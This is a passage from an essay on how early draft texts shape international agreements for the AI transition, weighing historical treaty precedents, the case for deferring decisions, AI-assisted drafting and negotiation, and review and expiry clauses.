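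Tordesillas supports their claim that states can act fast, but it is weaker evidence about the power of a first draft. In May 1493, at Spain's request, Pope Alexander VI had drawn a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde islands. The treaty kept the idea of a line, but Portugal, a strong naval power, got it moved to 370 leagues west of Cape Verde, which later helped give Portugal Brazil. France and England never accepted the division, Portuguese settlers went far beyond it, and Spain and Portugal set it aside in a treaty of 1750. Even so, the settlement had lasting effects, and it is part of why Brazilians speak Portuguese today.

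The first Geneva Convention is a better precedent. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, saw thousands of wounded soldiers left without care after the Battle of Solferino in 1859. His 1862 book proposed volunteer relief societies and an international agreement to protect them. A Geneva charity took up the idea and formed a committee of five, which organised a conference in 1863. The next year, 12 states signed a ten-article treaty.

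Outsiders shaped the 1864 Geneva Convention, though Henry Dunant's book *A Memory of Solferino* might have achieved little without a committee to promote its proposals. Dunant described a harm that armies already knew and proposed a remedy they could try. People writing about digital minds have no equivalent experience to draw on. The convention's early wording did not prevent later improvements, and governments revised it in 1906, 1929 and 1949.

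The US Constitution is the weakest of the three usual examples, at least as an account of drafting. John Locke's philosophy influenced its framers, but the *Federalist* essays cannot have supplied text for it, because they argued for its ratification and began to appear in October 1787, a month after delegates signed it.

The Virginia Plan, written largely by James Madison, is a closer parallel to a seed document, although Madison was a delegate rather than an outsider. The convention started from it in May 1787 and kept its three branches of government and two-chamber legislature. Delegates rejected its national veto over state laws and its allocation of seats in both chambers by population or wealth. Small states instead won equal representation in the Senate and a rule that no state can lose its equal vote there without its consent. Equal representation in the Senate has proved the hardest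 provision to change, and it came out of the bargaining, over Madison's opposition.

### Deciding later

An opposing view is that nobody should make lasting decisions during the transition. If a small group has to act to prevent a catastrophe, it should deal with the immediate danger and leave the long-term future to a process with no deadline. Waiting would do little harm once nobody could destroy the world in the meantime. People have outgrown many of the moral beliefs of earlier centuries, so making today's beliefs permanent would probably be a tragedy.

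This is a strong argument against detailed blueprints, but a text is still needed because someone must decide who takes part in the longer process, how they vote and what happens in the meantime. A group with that much power must also be willing to give it up. The argument works best as advice to write only a few rules for how to decide things later.

Leicht argues that specific policies for superintelligence written before AGI are likely to be misdirected, because nobody knows enough yet about the technology or the governments that will have to manage it. Such policies would become viable only once AGI is in wide use and the public can see what is at stake. Until then, Leicht thinks people should work on keeping politics stable by softening AI's effects on jobs, sharing access to AI and helping governments understand it.

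Leicht thinks being the first to suggest sound measures on jobs matters a great deal, because it can head off worse ones. This is a belief in something like first-draft advantage. The difference is that governments can already observe the labour market but not superintelligence. Leicht's argument would be much weaker if the step from AGI to superintelligence took weeks, a case the essay sets aside.

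Winter and Bullock also want to avoid early commitments, but they want governments to prepare on a huge scale. They would require AI companies to report on their most advanced systems, protect whistleblowers, pay for independent testing and hire far more experts. They argue that building such institutions takes years, so governments that wait for certainty will start too late. They also warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, which is a reason to delay detailed rules.

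Officials with new powers might look for excuses to use them, so the essay proposes that elected bodies supervise the agencies. Governments might also turn the powers against opponents, so the essay leaves out any large expansion of emergency authority. A further problem is that the benefits could be uneven. Countries with well-organised civil services kept more of their model investment treaties in negotiations, so a country that builds expertise now may also dominate the drafting later. Preserving options for the United States or the European Union could therefore reduce the options of poorer states.

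MacAskill and Moorhouse come closest to addressing this worry directly. They warn that early choices might be "unreflective but hard to reverse", and would leave some problems until AI can help solve them. But they would act sooner on problems that arrive before AI can help and on opportunities that close early. For example, they suggest an agreement that nobody sends settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, which would leave time to work out a fair division of space.

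Yet they treat the durability of early norms mainly as a reason to act. They note that the last major space agreement has remained nearly unchanged for almost 60 years, and that new norms could last into the period of explosive growth. That durability is also a reason for caution about what the norms contain. They are more careful about digital minds, putting research ahead of campaigning for particular rights.

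### If others are already writing

The main reply to this worry is that when a careful author holds back a proposal, a company, a ministry or a more confident author can still publish one. Negotiators in a hurry will then use whatever proposals they have, and the ideas in them may be worse.

This argument is persuasive, but it depends on a better draft replacing a worse one. The treaty evidence suggests that a text from a powerful state would often win anyway. The extra draft could also make a quick deal look possible. Leaders who would have postponed a decision for lack of a plan may go ahead once they have a polished draft.

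The two effects compete, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without the new draft there is a 30% chance of a hurried deal, and 80% of such deals would rest on bad ideas. Suppose the new draft reduces that 80% to 60%.

| | Chance of a hurried deal | Share resting on bad ideas | Chance of a bad, hurried deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author stays silent | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Author publishes, little extra haste | 35% | 60% | 21% |
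| Author publishes, much extra haste | 45% | 60% | 27% |

Publishing helps as long as the chance of a hurried deal stays below 40%. An outsider's draft is unlikely to raise that chance by much, because governments usually hurry for other reasons. The reply therefore seems mostly right for an ordinary author, provided the draft is better than its rivals. It is weaker for an author with official standing, whose text could persuade leaders that they are ready to decide.

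An author can also answer a bad draft by publishing only a criticism, or a single clause that postpones a decision. Either does less than a full alternative draft to make a premature settlement look finished.

### AI as a drafter

AI could weaken first-draft advantage by making it easier to draft a reply. In the three-state example, a 12-point burden of replying let the choice of drafter change the result by 24 points. If AI reduced that burden to two points, Midland would accept only texts between 48 and 52, and the choice of drafter could change the result by only four points. But a reply also requires approval from the capital and a search for allies. If these kept the burden at six points, the difference would be 12 points.

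AI could also compare a draft with thousands of earlier agreements and flag unusual clauses. It would probably have flagged the stray reference to Colombia, and it might flag a clause on asteroids that diplomats didn't think worth reading. Such checks would most weaken the premise about survival, which depends on people overlooking things.

The benefit could shrink if everyone used the same system. Suppose 20 delegations each have an independent 10% chance of noticing a flaw:

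Chance that at least one notices = 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

Now suppose the delegations all rely on one AI that has a 50% chance of noticing the flaw. Each delegation is five times as likely to find it, but the chance that anyone does falls from 88% to 50%. The company that supplies the AI would also influence which clauses it flags and which wording it suggests first, so part of the drafter's advantage would move to that company.

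Unequal access to AI could also change who holds the first-draft advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it is an open question who will have superintelligent assistance, and that it might be only a few company leaders or people in a single country. They also report that civil servants doing sensitive work in Britain and the United States cannot easily use the most powerful publicly available models. A delegation without a good system would face a counterpart that can produce a complete legal text, with replies to every objection, in an afternoon.

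Easier drafting would create more text for someone to sort. The European Convention's secretariat gained influence by sorting members' amendments. If AI led to ten times as many amendments, the chair's choice of software to summarise them could matter more than any delegation's draft.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest going further and letting AIs negotiate. AI delegates could exchange their governments' secrets, find a deal, report only the result and forget the rest. Lowland could then reveal its real limit of 40 without fear that others would exploit it. But such talks would leave no record of the reasons for each clause, so people revising the treaty later would find it harder to judge whether those reasons still applied.

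The experimental evidence on AI negotiators is indirect. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared the tactics in 1,000 rounds of negotiation from human games of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, with those of three small language models in the same kind of negotiation. The models' tactics differed substantially from people's, and all three fell short in sharing personal thoughts and offering reassurance. However, the models had between 8 and 24 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and negotiating differently does not necessarily mean getting worse deals. The study also concerns talk between players, not the drafting of legal text. For now, the prediction that AI will weaken or move the drafter's advantage rests mainly on reasoning about costs and access.

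### Writing a proposal that others can correct

An author who decides to publish can reduce the risk of entrenching immature ideas by encouraging rival drafts, since competition kept any single model from dominating investment treaties. Very different proposals for AI already exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances in AI. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, aims to share AI's benefits and make legitimate decisions as well as manage the risks.

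Competition between model treaties also left some developing countries with inconsistent investment treaties. Rival drafts are most useful if a small delegation can compare them clause by clause, so authors should cover topics in the same order and explain where they disagree. An AI system could prepare the comparison, but delegations would benefit from using more than one system.

Technical rules date quickly, so it helps to state the assumptions behind them. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. An author who proposes such a threshold could write beside it, "This assumes that dangerous models will be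 expensive to train," so that negotiators would know when to discard the number.

The SB 1047 case shows that rules need this kind of warning, but negotiators might not read it. It is safer to put the condition into the rule itself. Winter and Bullock favour rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, and definitions that a regulator can update without new legislation.

Review clauses have the most historical support. The United States and its partners created Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent terms began five years later, and the new agreements took effect four years after that. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped bring other countries in. The US Constitution offers a starker comparison between provisions with and without an end date. It barred Congress from prohibiting the import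 of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment to that rule until then. Congress outlawed the trade from the first day it could. The protection for states' equal votes in the Senate has no end date and remains in force.

The review period should depend on how fast things are changing. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should expire after 19 years. If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, those 19 years would contain 190 years' worth of technological change. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, which would make the review come sooner if AI development accelerated.

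Temporary rules can still become permanent through repeated renewal. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* proposes that the one-month convention could adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it, so that delegates could keep extending their time to think. A reader objected that this could be a gradual slide into lock-in, first for a month, then a year, then longer. The reviews could prevent this only if each renewal had a real chance of failing.

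The rule for what follows a failed review therefore matters as much as the review's date. In the three-state example, suppose the treaty is set at 40 and only unanimous consent can change it. If the treaty continues when the states disagree, it stays at 40. If it lapses and the world returns to 20, Highland can again get 40 if it drafts the new text, while Lowland can get 30 if it drafts instead. An expiry date reopens the bargaining and gives new power to whichever state drafts the renewal or can best do without one.

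An expiry date would be dangerous in a promise between rivals to share the gains from AI, because the winner could wait until the promise expired. Such promises should continue unless all sides agree to change them. Rules on digital minds or distant space resources should lapse unless governments renew them, because today's drafters are most likely to be wrong about those subjects.
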